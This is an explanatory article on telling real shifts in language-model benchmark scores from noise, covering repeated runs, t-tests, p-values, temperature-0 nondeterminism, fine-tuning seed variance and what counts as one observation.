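# Testing whether a language model's evaluation scores have shifted: repeated runs, t-tests, multiple comparisons and unequal variances

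## What it means to test for a shift in scores

Developers measure what a language model can do by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. When they change the model, they run the benchmark again and compare the two scores. But the score would probably have changed a little even if they had left the model alone. Testing for a shift in scores means working out whether a difference is too large to be explained by that variation.

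A model answers 310 of 500 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 62%. Its developer rewrites the instructions that go before each question, runs the benchmark once more, and gets 320 correct answers, or 64%. The developer wants to know whether the new instructions helped.

Nobody can tell from those two numbers. The observed difference of 2 percentage points describes only two runs. If the developer ran the old instructions a thousand times, their average score would settle near some value, called the long-run mean. The new instructions have one too, and she wants to know the gap between the two means, which is the true difference. It might be 2 points or 5 or zero, or the new instructions might be slightly worse and have had a lucky run. Chance differences of this size are common. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the total moved by about a point when an AI judge graded the same answers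 again, and in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one unchanged setup scored anywhere from 57.9% to 76.8%.

### Conditions and runs

A condition is one fixed setup: this model, with this prompt, these settings and this way of scoring. An evaluation run is one complete pass of a condition through the benchmark, and it yields one score. The scores from all the runs of one condition form a group. (Usage varies. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, "evaluation" means the set of tasks itself, which many people call a benchmark.)

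The developer in the example changed only the prompt, the text the model receives. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the numbers inside it. Training is partly random, because the software shuffles the examples and makes other random choices. The same recipe with a different random seed, the number that fixes those choices, gives a slightly different model. One complete fine-tune is a training run, and repeating it is different from rerunning the benchmark on the model it produced.

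Scores can change even when the condition stays the same, partly because a language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely continuation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches users' requests together. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as causes, and says evaluators often wrongly treat models as if the same input always gave the same output. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the resulting habit a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers print the top score in bold and often don't consider whether its lead could be noise.

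### Five scores by hand

Suppose the developer runs the old prompt five times and gets 62, 60, 63, 59 and 61 per cent. Weighing laboratories face the same kind of problem, and *Statistical Techniques* (2019), a guide for them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard formulas.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores: 305 / 5 = 61.

The standard deviation, or spread, is the typical distance of single scores from their mean:

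s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here xᵢ is each score, x̄ is the mean and n is the number of scores. The five scores differ from the mean by 1, −1, 2, −2 and 0 points. Squaring those differences gives 1, 1, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 10. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is 1.58 points. The formula uses n − 1 because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, so the squared differences tend to be smaller than they would be from the true mean. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 makes up for that. The 4 is called the degrees of freedom, because the five differences must add up to zero and any four of them therefore determine the fifth.

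The standard error is the typical error of an estimate, in this case of the mean. For a mean of n independent scores it is

SE = s / √n = 1.58 / √5 = 0.71 points

If the developer collected many batches of five runs and took the mean of each batch, those means would scatter by about 0.7 points, which is the standard error. It is easily confused with the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary and stays around 1.6 points however many runs she does. The standard error shrinks as she adds runs, but she needs 20 to halve it.

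A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the long-run mean:

x̄ ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom. NIST (2015) lists it as 2.78 for 4 degrees of freedom and 2.26 for 9, and it approaches 1.96 as the degrees of freedom increase. It is larger for small groups because s is an estimate, and an imprecise one when it comes from only five scores. The interval is 61 ± 2.78 × 0.71, or from 59.0% to 63.0%.

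The "95%" describes the procedure for calculating intervals. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, and the formula's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals she calculated would contain the long-run mean. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that any single interval either contains the mean or doesn't. They also calculate that, even in the ideal case, the estimate from a second study of the same design falls inside the first study's interval only 83% of the time, so the 95% doesn't apply to forecasts of the next result.

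The new prompt's single score of 64% lies outside the interval from 59 to 63, but this doesn't establish a shift, because the interval is for the old prompt's mean and 64% is the score of one run. The matching range for one further run of the *old* prompt is 61 ± 2.78 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5), or from 56.2% to 65.8%, so the old prompt could easily have produced a score of 64%.

All five runs also used the same 500 questions, so they measure only how well the model does on those questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the performance across all the similar questions that could have been in the benchmark. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were chosen.

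### The general form of a test

The developer also runs the new prompt five times and gets 64, 61, 65, 62 and 63. The mean is 63, and the standard deviation is again 1.58. The means differ by 2 points. How surprising would that difference be if the prompts were equally good?

That "if" is the null hypothesis: the assumption that the true difference is zero. The developer need not believe it. She adopts it to see what chance alone would do, and for that she needs a measure of how large 2 points is next to the noise. Nearly all tests for a difference between means use the same one:

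test statistic = observed difference / standard error of that difference

Each mean has a standard error of 0.71. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1.0 point, and the statistic is 2 / 1.0 = 2.0. She compares this with a reference distribution, which describes how often the statistic takes each value when the null hypothesis holds. For two groups of five with equal spreads, that is the t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, 4 from each group. According to NIST's table, 95% of values in this distribution lie between −2.31 and 2.31, so 2.0 falls short of the cut-off.

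An invented example from Miller shows how much dividing by the standard error can matter. Two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three benchmarks. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics questions in many languages. Counting wins favours Dreadnought, but the standard errors of the three differences are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so the ratios are about 3.6, 1.5 and 1.6. Only Galleon's win exceeds 1.96, the cut-off with many questions. Miller estimates the noise from the scatter across questions rather than across repeated runs, but the test has the same form.

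### The p-value and its threshold

The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For the two prompts it is 0.08. If the prompts were equally good, about 8 in 100 comparisons with groups of five would give a test statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction.

Greenland and colleagues emphasize that a p-value depends not only on the null hypothesis but on every other assumption behind the calculation, including assumptions about how people ran the study and chose what to report. If the provider updated the model between the two batches of runs without announcing it, or the developer tried ten prompts and reported only the best, that alone could produce a small p-value.

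By convention, people call a difference statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues trace this threshold to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who proposed it as a mark of results worth further attention (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, 2026). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson later built a stricter scheme, in which the researcher sets the threshold beforehand to limit how often she goes wrong in the long run. Current practice blends the two. The choice of 5% has no mathematical basis, but a threshold limits the long-run error rate only if the researcher chooses it before seeing the data.

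A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when the true difference is zero. A developer who repeatedly compared identical prompts at the 5% threshold would find a significant difference in about one comparison out of 20. Missing a difference that exists is a Type II error. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a stated size. For example, with five runs per prompt and a spread of 1.6 points, a test at the 5% threshold detects a true improvement of 2 points only about four times in ten.

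A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers power. Improving both requires collecting more runs or making each run less noisy. Even with fairly high power, two tests of the same real effect can disagree. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two teams each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that only one of them detects it.

### Two misreadings

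**A p-value is not the probability that there is no difference.** The 0.08 above was calculated by assuming that the prompts are equally good, so it doesn't mean there is an 8% chance that they are. Working out that chance also requires knowing how often prompt changes help. Suppose a team tries 100 changes, of which 10 help, and its tests have 40% power. It will detect about 4 of the 10. Of the 90 changes that make no difference, about 4 or 5 will also be significant at the 5% threshold. About half of the team's significant results are then false positives, even though each has a p-value of 0.05 or less.

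Even researchers and methodology instructors misinterpret significant results. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every kind of group. One of those studies gave people in psychology six false statements about a significant result. All of the students, about 90% of the researchers and 80% of the methodology instructors believed at least one of them.

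**A non-significant result does not show that two conditions are equal.** *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, gives the American Statistical Association's position that a relatively large p-value does not imply evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. For the two prompts, the confidence interval for the difference is 2 ± 2.31 × 1.0, or −0.3 to 4.3 points. This interval includes zero, but it also includes an improvement of 4 points, which most developers would welcome.

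Greenland and colleagues give the example of two trials with the same estimated difference of exactly 3. One has a standard error of 2 and p = 0.13; the other has a standard error of 1 and p = 0.003. A reader who looks only at the p-values will think the results conflict, although they differ only in precision. Showing confidence intervals helps somewhat. Among Australian students in the review by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% read non-significant results as "no effect" when shown significance tests, compared with 13% when shown confidence intervals.

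### The decisions, in order

A developer who wants to know whether scores of 62% and 64% reflect a real difference should make nearly all her choices about the test before she sees a score. She first has to decide what to repeat. Rerunning the benchmark may be enough for a prompt change, but it isn't enough for a fine-tune, because ten evaluation runs of one fine-tuned model don't show whether the training recipe would work a second time. She then has to decide how many repeats to run, which depends on the spread of the scores and the smallest difference she would care about.

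The choice of test depends on whether the data are whole-run scores or answers to each question, and on whether the conditions have similar spreads. Welch's t-test, for example, does not require equal spreads. Comparing more than two conditions also requires a correction for the number of comparisons. Six prompts make 15 pairs, and each pair tested can produce a false positive. The evaluator then has to judge whether the observed difference, and the other values within its confidence interval, would be large enough to act on.

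## How far scores move when nothing has been changed

The developer's five scores, with a spread of about 1.6 percentage points, were only an example. Several research teams have measured the real spread by running one condition many times without changing anything.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent is a language model that works in many steps and uses tools, such as a command line. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In each one, the agent has to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check the fix. The team combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and ran each pair at two temperatures, the recommended one and zero. They ran each of these twelve setups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

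The table gives the mean score in per cent and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation of the ten runs in points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
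| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points in the steadiest setup and 6.0 in the least steady. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A researcher who got the lower score before editing a prompt and the higher one after would have measured a 5-point improvement even if the edit had no effect.

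Gaps like these grow with the number of runs, since more runs give more chances of an extreme score. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with more runs, so it is better for comparing studies. Its median across the twelve setups was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found a median of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

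### How often two runs of one system differ by 3 points

Take a system whose single runs have a spread of 1.5 points, and run it twice. The errors of the two runs combine as before, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 points

A difference of 3 points is 3 / 2.12 = 1.41 of these standard deviations away from zero. About 16% of a normal distribution lies at least this far from the mean, counting both sides, so two single runs of the same system differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The second run scores higher in half of those cases, so about 8% of changes that have no effect would appear to raise the score by at least 3 points.

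The same calculation for the smallest, median and largest spreads on SWE-bench Verified gives these chances:

| Spread of single runs | Differ by 2 points or more | By 3 points or more | By 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 points | 35% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.8 points | 43% | 24% | 5% |

The percentages in the table assume that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each group of ten scores for departures from it, and eleven of the twelve groups passed at the 5% threshold. The one failure is unsurprising, because twelve normally distributed groups would produce at least one about 46% of the time. Ten scores are too few to reveal a mild departure, though, so the percentages are approximate.

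Some differences are far too large to be this kind of noise. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, an 11-point difference, with a spread of 1.0 point in both groups. But claimed improvements of 2 or 3 points are common, and a single pair of runs can't show whether they are real.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not the spread in scores. In all six pairs in the first table, the spread at temperature 0 is at least as large as at the recommended temperature. The increases may be chance, because ten runs only narrow a standard deviation to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

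At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and at temperature 0 the software picks the token with the highest score. The text can still vary between runs because the token scores vary slightly. Computers store most of these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add them.

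On a machine that keeps only three digits, the order of addition can change the sum. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may split up the additions differently when the batch size changes (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main cause. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the lab's reply that the computation of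 a model's scores usually contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first, whereas the load on nearly all servers varies unpredictably.

Fixing the random seed doesn't always make runs repeatable either, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Yuan, Li and colleagues. The seed controls the random draw, but the rounding differences arise before that draw. Engineers can remove many of the causes, with some trade-offs, but a developer who sends requests to a provider's server can't choose how those requests are batched.

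A rounding difference is tiny and usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where a small numerical change turns "eggs" into "butter". Because the model chooses each token based on the text so far, the difference between the two outputs can then grow.

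Agents write long texts, so repeated runs have many opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32. Temperature 0 delayed the divergence, but it still came within about the first 1% of the attempt.

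In one task, the agent had to add a method to part of Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then wrote a plan to search for a particular class, and the other wrote a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file without checking that it was the right one, and inserted its change where it broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

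This is one selected case, so it can't show how often an early difference in wording decides the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, including pairs that both succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because small differences have more time to build up, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. The tools may also add variation, for instance when a command takes longer in one run than in another.

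Even where temperature 0 reduces noise, scores measured there may differ from those at the temperature used in deployment. A developer who evaluated DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 for repeatability, then deployed it at the recommended setting, would have measured a system 11 points worse than the one her users get.

### Which scores move more, and which less

A score is a total over tasks. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the tasks vary independently of each other, the spread of the score is

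s = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / N

where N is the number of tasks. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, contributes nothing to the sum. A task with even odds contributes the most. The spread therefore depends on how many tasks could go either way, and on how many tasks there are in total.

In a typical set of five runs at the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solves 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome varies between runs for about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figure is about 27%. Much of this variation averages out over 500 tasks, so the scores have spreads of only 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

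LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks, in which an agent has to find and use the right tools from a large collection. The 23 runs on this benchmark scored from 57.9% to 76.8%, or 55 to 73 tasks, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. At that spread, two runs of the same setup differ by 3 points or more about 69% of the time.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* explains that part of this variation comes from the agent and part from the grading. LiveMCPBench's default scorer uses one language model to write a list of key points for the task, then uses a model to judge the attempt against that list. It writes a new list in every run, so the same attempt can be graded more strictly in one run than in another. Because the experiment reran everything each time, it can't show how much of the 5.4 points came from the agent and how much from the grader. Separating the two would require grading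 one fixed set of attempts repeatedly.

If all 95 tasks had the same 69.4% chance of success, the formula would give a spread of 4.7 points, the largest possible for independent tasks with that average. The measured spread is a little higher, so something may have raised or lowered scores on many tasks together within a run, though 23 runs are too few to be sure.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had much steadier scores. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times at its low reasoning-effort setting on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which the agent operates a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It received the same score in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks. Four runs scored 91.62% overall and one scored 87.62%.

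The standard deviation of those five totals is 1.79 points, about the same as for the noisiest setup on SWE-bench Verified. Astra is far more consistent from task to task than any of the agents there, but its score is still noisy because the benchmark is small. Each OSWorld task is worth 2 points instead of 0.2, and in its lowest-scoring run Astra failed two tasks that it otherwise solved. On the same 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% at low reasoning effort and 91.6% at high effort, a gap no larger than the one between two runs of the unchanged Astra setup.

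Noise of this size can also change a ranking. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies and twelve models on six sets of tasks, running each configuration 30 times. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for getting an answer out of a model, such as asking it to think step by step or letting it search through many partial solutions. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the next best in only 77% of comparisons between single runs. The best model beat the runner-up in 88%.

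The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would give 50%. If both strategies have bell-shaped scores with equal spreads, 77% corresponds to a true difference of only about one standard deviation of a single run. If someone ran each strategy once, the better one would fail to score higher nearly a quarter of the time.

Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the spread. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero didn't reduce it, and in several cases the middle half of the scores covered a wider range at zero. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average scores but left the confidence intervals about as wide as before. More reasoning effort raised the cost without reliably improving quality or stability.

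In the Game of 24, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, the search strategies use a fallible evaluator to judge partial solutions. Replacing it with one that was always correct did help, raising the scores and bringing the runs closer together. This fits the suspicion about LiveMCPBench's grader, although the evaluator here guides the search and doesn't assign the final score.

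### Training the same recipe again

All of these experiments reran finished models. Two other teams repeated the fine-tuning as well.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by the models' scores on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. After weeks of these comparisons, they used one recipe to train a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters three times, changing only the random seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting values of some of the weights added for fine-tuning. The three resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

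The standard deviation is 4.4 points. If training results follow a bell curve with that spread, two models from the same recipe will differ by 3 points or more about 63% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute all of the variation to training, because they evaluated the models at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues' findings suggest that some of it may be evaluation noise, but a 7.7-point gap on 1,000 questions is too large for noise to be the main explanation.

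In one of the checks, the low-scoring model failed to write the final answer line in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two models. Its logic score fell from about 55% to 36%. The recipe may occasionally fail, perhaps in about one run in three, rather than produce scores scattered evenly around a mean, but three runs are too few to tell which is happening.

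Kirouane and Petrocheilos had to give up five conclusions they had written down. They had attributed score differences to better selection of training examples, a better corpus (the body of training text) and a changed training schedule, but every difference was smaller than the 7.7 points between two seeds. They had also built five more corpora because the scores weren't improving, trying to fix a problem they could not reliably measure.

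Kirouane and Petrocheilos picked the 15,607 examples with the clearest reasoning structure from a pool of 62,562 and predicted that these would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. The chosen examples gave 69.5% and the random ones 69.0%, and they concluded that selection "does nothing". But with a spread of 4.4 points, a half-point difference between two models is also compatible with a true benefit of several points. Their result removes the evidence that selection helps, but it is not strong evidence that selection is useless.

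How well do three models measure the spread itself? Rather badly. If the results are normally distributed, the quantity (n − 1)s² / σ², where s is the estimated spread and σ the true one, follows a known distribution called chi-square. With 2 degrees of freedom, 95% of its values lie between 0.0506 and 7.38. Solving for σ gives an interval from

4.4 × √(2 / 7.38) = 2.3 points to 4.4 × √(2 / 0.0506) = 27.7 points

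The upper end is hardly believable for a fine-tune that usually works, but the lower end matters because, if the true spread were 2.3 points, the team's largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, would have fallen only just short of significance. With three seeds, the team could tell that its earlier confidence had no basis, but not how wrong each conclusion was.

That 6.3-point difference was the exception. It came from a comparison between models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning and models that then received a second phase of training with ordinary conversations mixed in. The team trained fifteen models of these two kinds during the project. The six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6%, and the nine with a second phase averaged 66.7%. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings between the two groups.

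Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested this difference with a permutation test, which does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. If the second phase made no difference, any six of the fifteen scores could equally well have been labelled "reasoning-only". There are 5,005 ways to choose those six. The test calculates the difference for each choice and counts how many are at least as large as the one observed. The p-value, which is the share of choices that meet this condition, was 0.0008, or about 4 of the 5,005.

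A rough calculation shows what the extra models contributed. With a spread of 4.4 points, a difference between two single models has a standard error of 6.2 points, so 6.3 points is a ratio of 1.0, well within the noise. For averages of six and nine models the standard error is

4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9) = 2.3 points

and the difference of 6.9 points is 3.0 times as large.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the fifteen models were left over from the project's history, not produced by a planned experiment. The version of the corpus also varied within both groups, so it could account for part of the difference. When they shuffled labels only among models trained on the same version, just 16 arrangements remained, and the real one ranked second, for a p-value of 2/16 = 0.125. The lowest p-value this stricter test could have given was 1/16, or 0.0625, so its failure to reach 0.05 is little evidence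 against an effect. A new experiment with the corpus versions balanced would settle whether the effect is real. The effect also applies only to the Qwen model. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the order was reversed, with one training run in each group.

The three models, each trained with a different seed, all scored 1.00 on the measure of how much of their reasoning was in Greek, and their median reasoning length only ranged from 132 to 152 words. The original model had not produced predominantly Greek reasoning in any of 1,000 attempts. One training run is enough to detect a change that large, but not to detect a change in accuracy on the same questions. A developer who tracks several measures has to measure the noise in each one separately.

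Safety scores also depend on the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless, general-purpose instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and scored harmfulness as the share that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, trained for four passes through the same data, scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

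They evaluated these models at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap includes both training noise and evaluation noise. It is also the widest gap they found. Their main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held in every combination regardless of the seed. Finer comparisons were less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded otherwise.

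### Comparing a condition with itself

The noise in an evaluation's scores depends on the model, the benchmark and the grader, so a developer has to measure it for her own setup. She can do this with an A/A test, in which she runs the unchanged condition twice and compares the two runs as if they were different conditions. The true difference is zero, so any difference she measures is noise.

Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested a memory aid for coding agents. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software cuts the earlier part, and the agent loses what it had found. Renor wanted to know whether Google's Gemma 4 31B would solve more tasks if the software automatically showed it its last finding again. As a control, before judging the effect, he compared the agent without this reminder against itself on 48 tasks.

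Nine of the 48 tasks had different outcomes in the two runs, even though nothing had been changed between them. The second run solved six tasks that the first had failed and failed three that the first had solved, so the total rose from 25 to 28, a gain of 6.3 percentage points.

The number of flipped tasks is more informative than this net gain, which could easily have been zero. Each flip moves the total up or down by one task. If the directions are random, nine flips typically change the total by √9 = 3 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is 3/48, or about 6.3 points. Renor calculates that with this much flipping, a comparison on 48 tasks can reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

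With the reminder, the agent solved 29 of the tasks, compared with 25 in the first run without it, an apparent gain of 8.3 percentage points. Only six tasks changed outcome, fewer than between two runs with identical setups. The agent with the reminder solved five of those six, but the agent without it solved the same five in its second run. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks on which the two conditions disagree, gives p = 0.22.

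Renor then registered a plan for 50 new tasks before running them. The agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it, a loss of 10.0 points. Over all 98 tasks the totals were 47 and 48, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.3. The new tasks ran on different hardware, so the reminder may have helped slightly in one setting and hurt in the other. The first 48 tasks alone, run once each way, would have supported a claim that the reminder helps, which the results on the next 50 contradicted.

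A same-against-same comparison measures only the sources of randomness that are rerun. Two evaluation runs of one model are the right control for a change to the prompt or, as in Renor's case, to the agent's software. To test a new training recipe, the developer has to train another model with the old recipe and a different seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this only after they had built their extra corpora, and they advise others to do it before comparing any recipes.

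## What counts as one observation: questions, answers, evaluation runs and training runs

A developer who runs a 500-question benchmark ten times has 5,000 graded answers. She could count these as 5,000 observations, 500, ten or one. Her choice greatly affects the standard error, and the right choice depends on what she wants to claim.

### The claim decides what to repeat

Suppose she has fine-tuned a model and saved the result, which developers call a checkpoint. She might want to make any of these claims:

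| Claim | What she has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint does better on these questions | Evaluation runs |
| This checkpoint does better on questions of this kind | Questions |
| This training recipe helps | Training runs |
| This type of prompt helps | Wordings of the prompt |

The first two claims correspond to NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. More evaluation runs average out the random variation in the model's answers, but not the random variation from the choice of benchmark questions.

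*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Both always give the same answers, so rerunning the benchmark would show the same 2-point lead every time. But if each model has a 50% chance of answering a newly chosen question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed the lead.

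*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports run-to-run spreads below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, but warns against using these spreads to judge whether two models differ.

Wang makes the same objection to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Its published intervals include only run-to-run noise, so they are fine for a claim about those tasks but too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general. Wang thinks people rarely want a claim about only the tasks tested, except in cases like a driving test with published questions. A developer who checks every update against a fixed list of requests that her users depend on would be another exception.

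For a claim about a training recipe, each training run supplies one observation, no matter how many times the resulting checkpoint is evaluated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a comparison of two methods. The test result was correct for the two runs compared, but there were too few runs to estimate how much each method varies, so the test couldn't establish that the methods differed.

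Variation between prompts is easy to overlook. Comparing ten runs of one step-by-step instruction with ten runs of one short instruction shows which of those two prompts works better, but not whether step-by-step instructions help in general, since another wording might have done worse. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models in classroom instruction, therefore tests every model with every prompt and estimates how much of the error comes from the prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used only two prompt templates in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), and they avoid concluding that prompts make no difference.

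### Splitting the variance of a score

How much does it help to ask each question several times? Miller answers this by splitting the score on question i into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The luck averages zero on every question, so it is uncorrelated with xᵢ and the variances add:

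Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

Var(x) is the between-question variance, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The variance of the scores for repeated answers to question i is σᵢ², and its average over all questions, E[σᵢ²], is the within-question variance. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, then σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the between-question and within-question variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy.

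Now let the model answer each of N questions K times, and average the K answers to each question. Averaging divides the variance of the luck by K, and the squared standard error of the score becomes

SE² = ( Var(x) + E[σᵢ²] / K ) / N

Raising K reduces only the within-question part. Raising N reduces everything.

Miller considers a case where the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half, but further repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

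Sometimes the developer can remove the within-question variance without repeating any questions. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, she can use the probability it assigned to the correct option as the score.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. On a true-or-false benchmark with the same evenly spread probabilities, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question right if pᵢ was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one answer per question is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature zero resampling can't reduce it. The average score can also shift, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the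 expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

### The same tasks or new ones

Among the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times on 500 coding tasks, one averaged 63.5% with a run-to-run spread of 1.1 points. For a claim about these same 500 tasks, the ten run scores are the observations:

SE = 1.1 / √10 = 0.35 points

For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the calculation takes a few more steps. The total variance of one answer is

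0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232

The variance of a run's score on fixed tasks is the within-question variance divided by the number of tasks. Multiplying the squared spread by 500 therefore recovers it:

500 × 0.011² = 0.0605

The between-question variance is what remains, 0.232 − 0.0605 = 0.171. With ten answers per task,

SE = √( (0.171 + 0.0605 / 10) / 500 ) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

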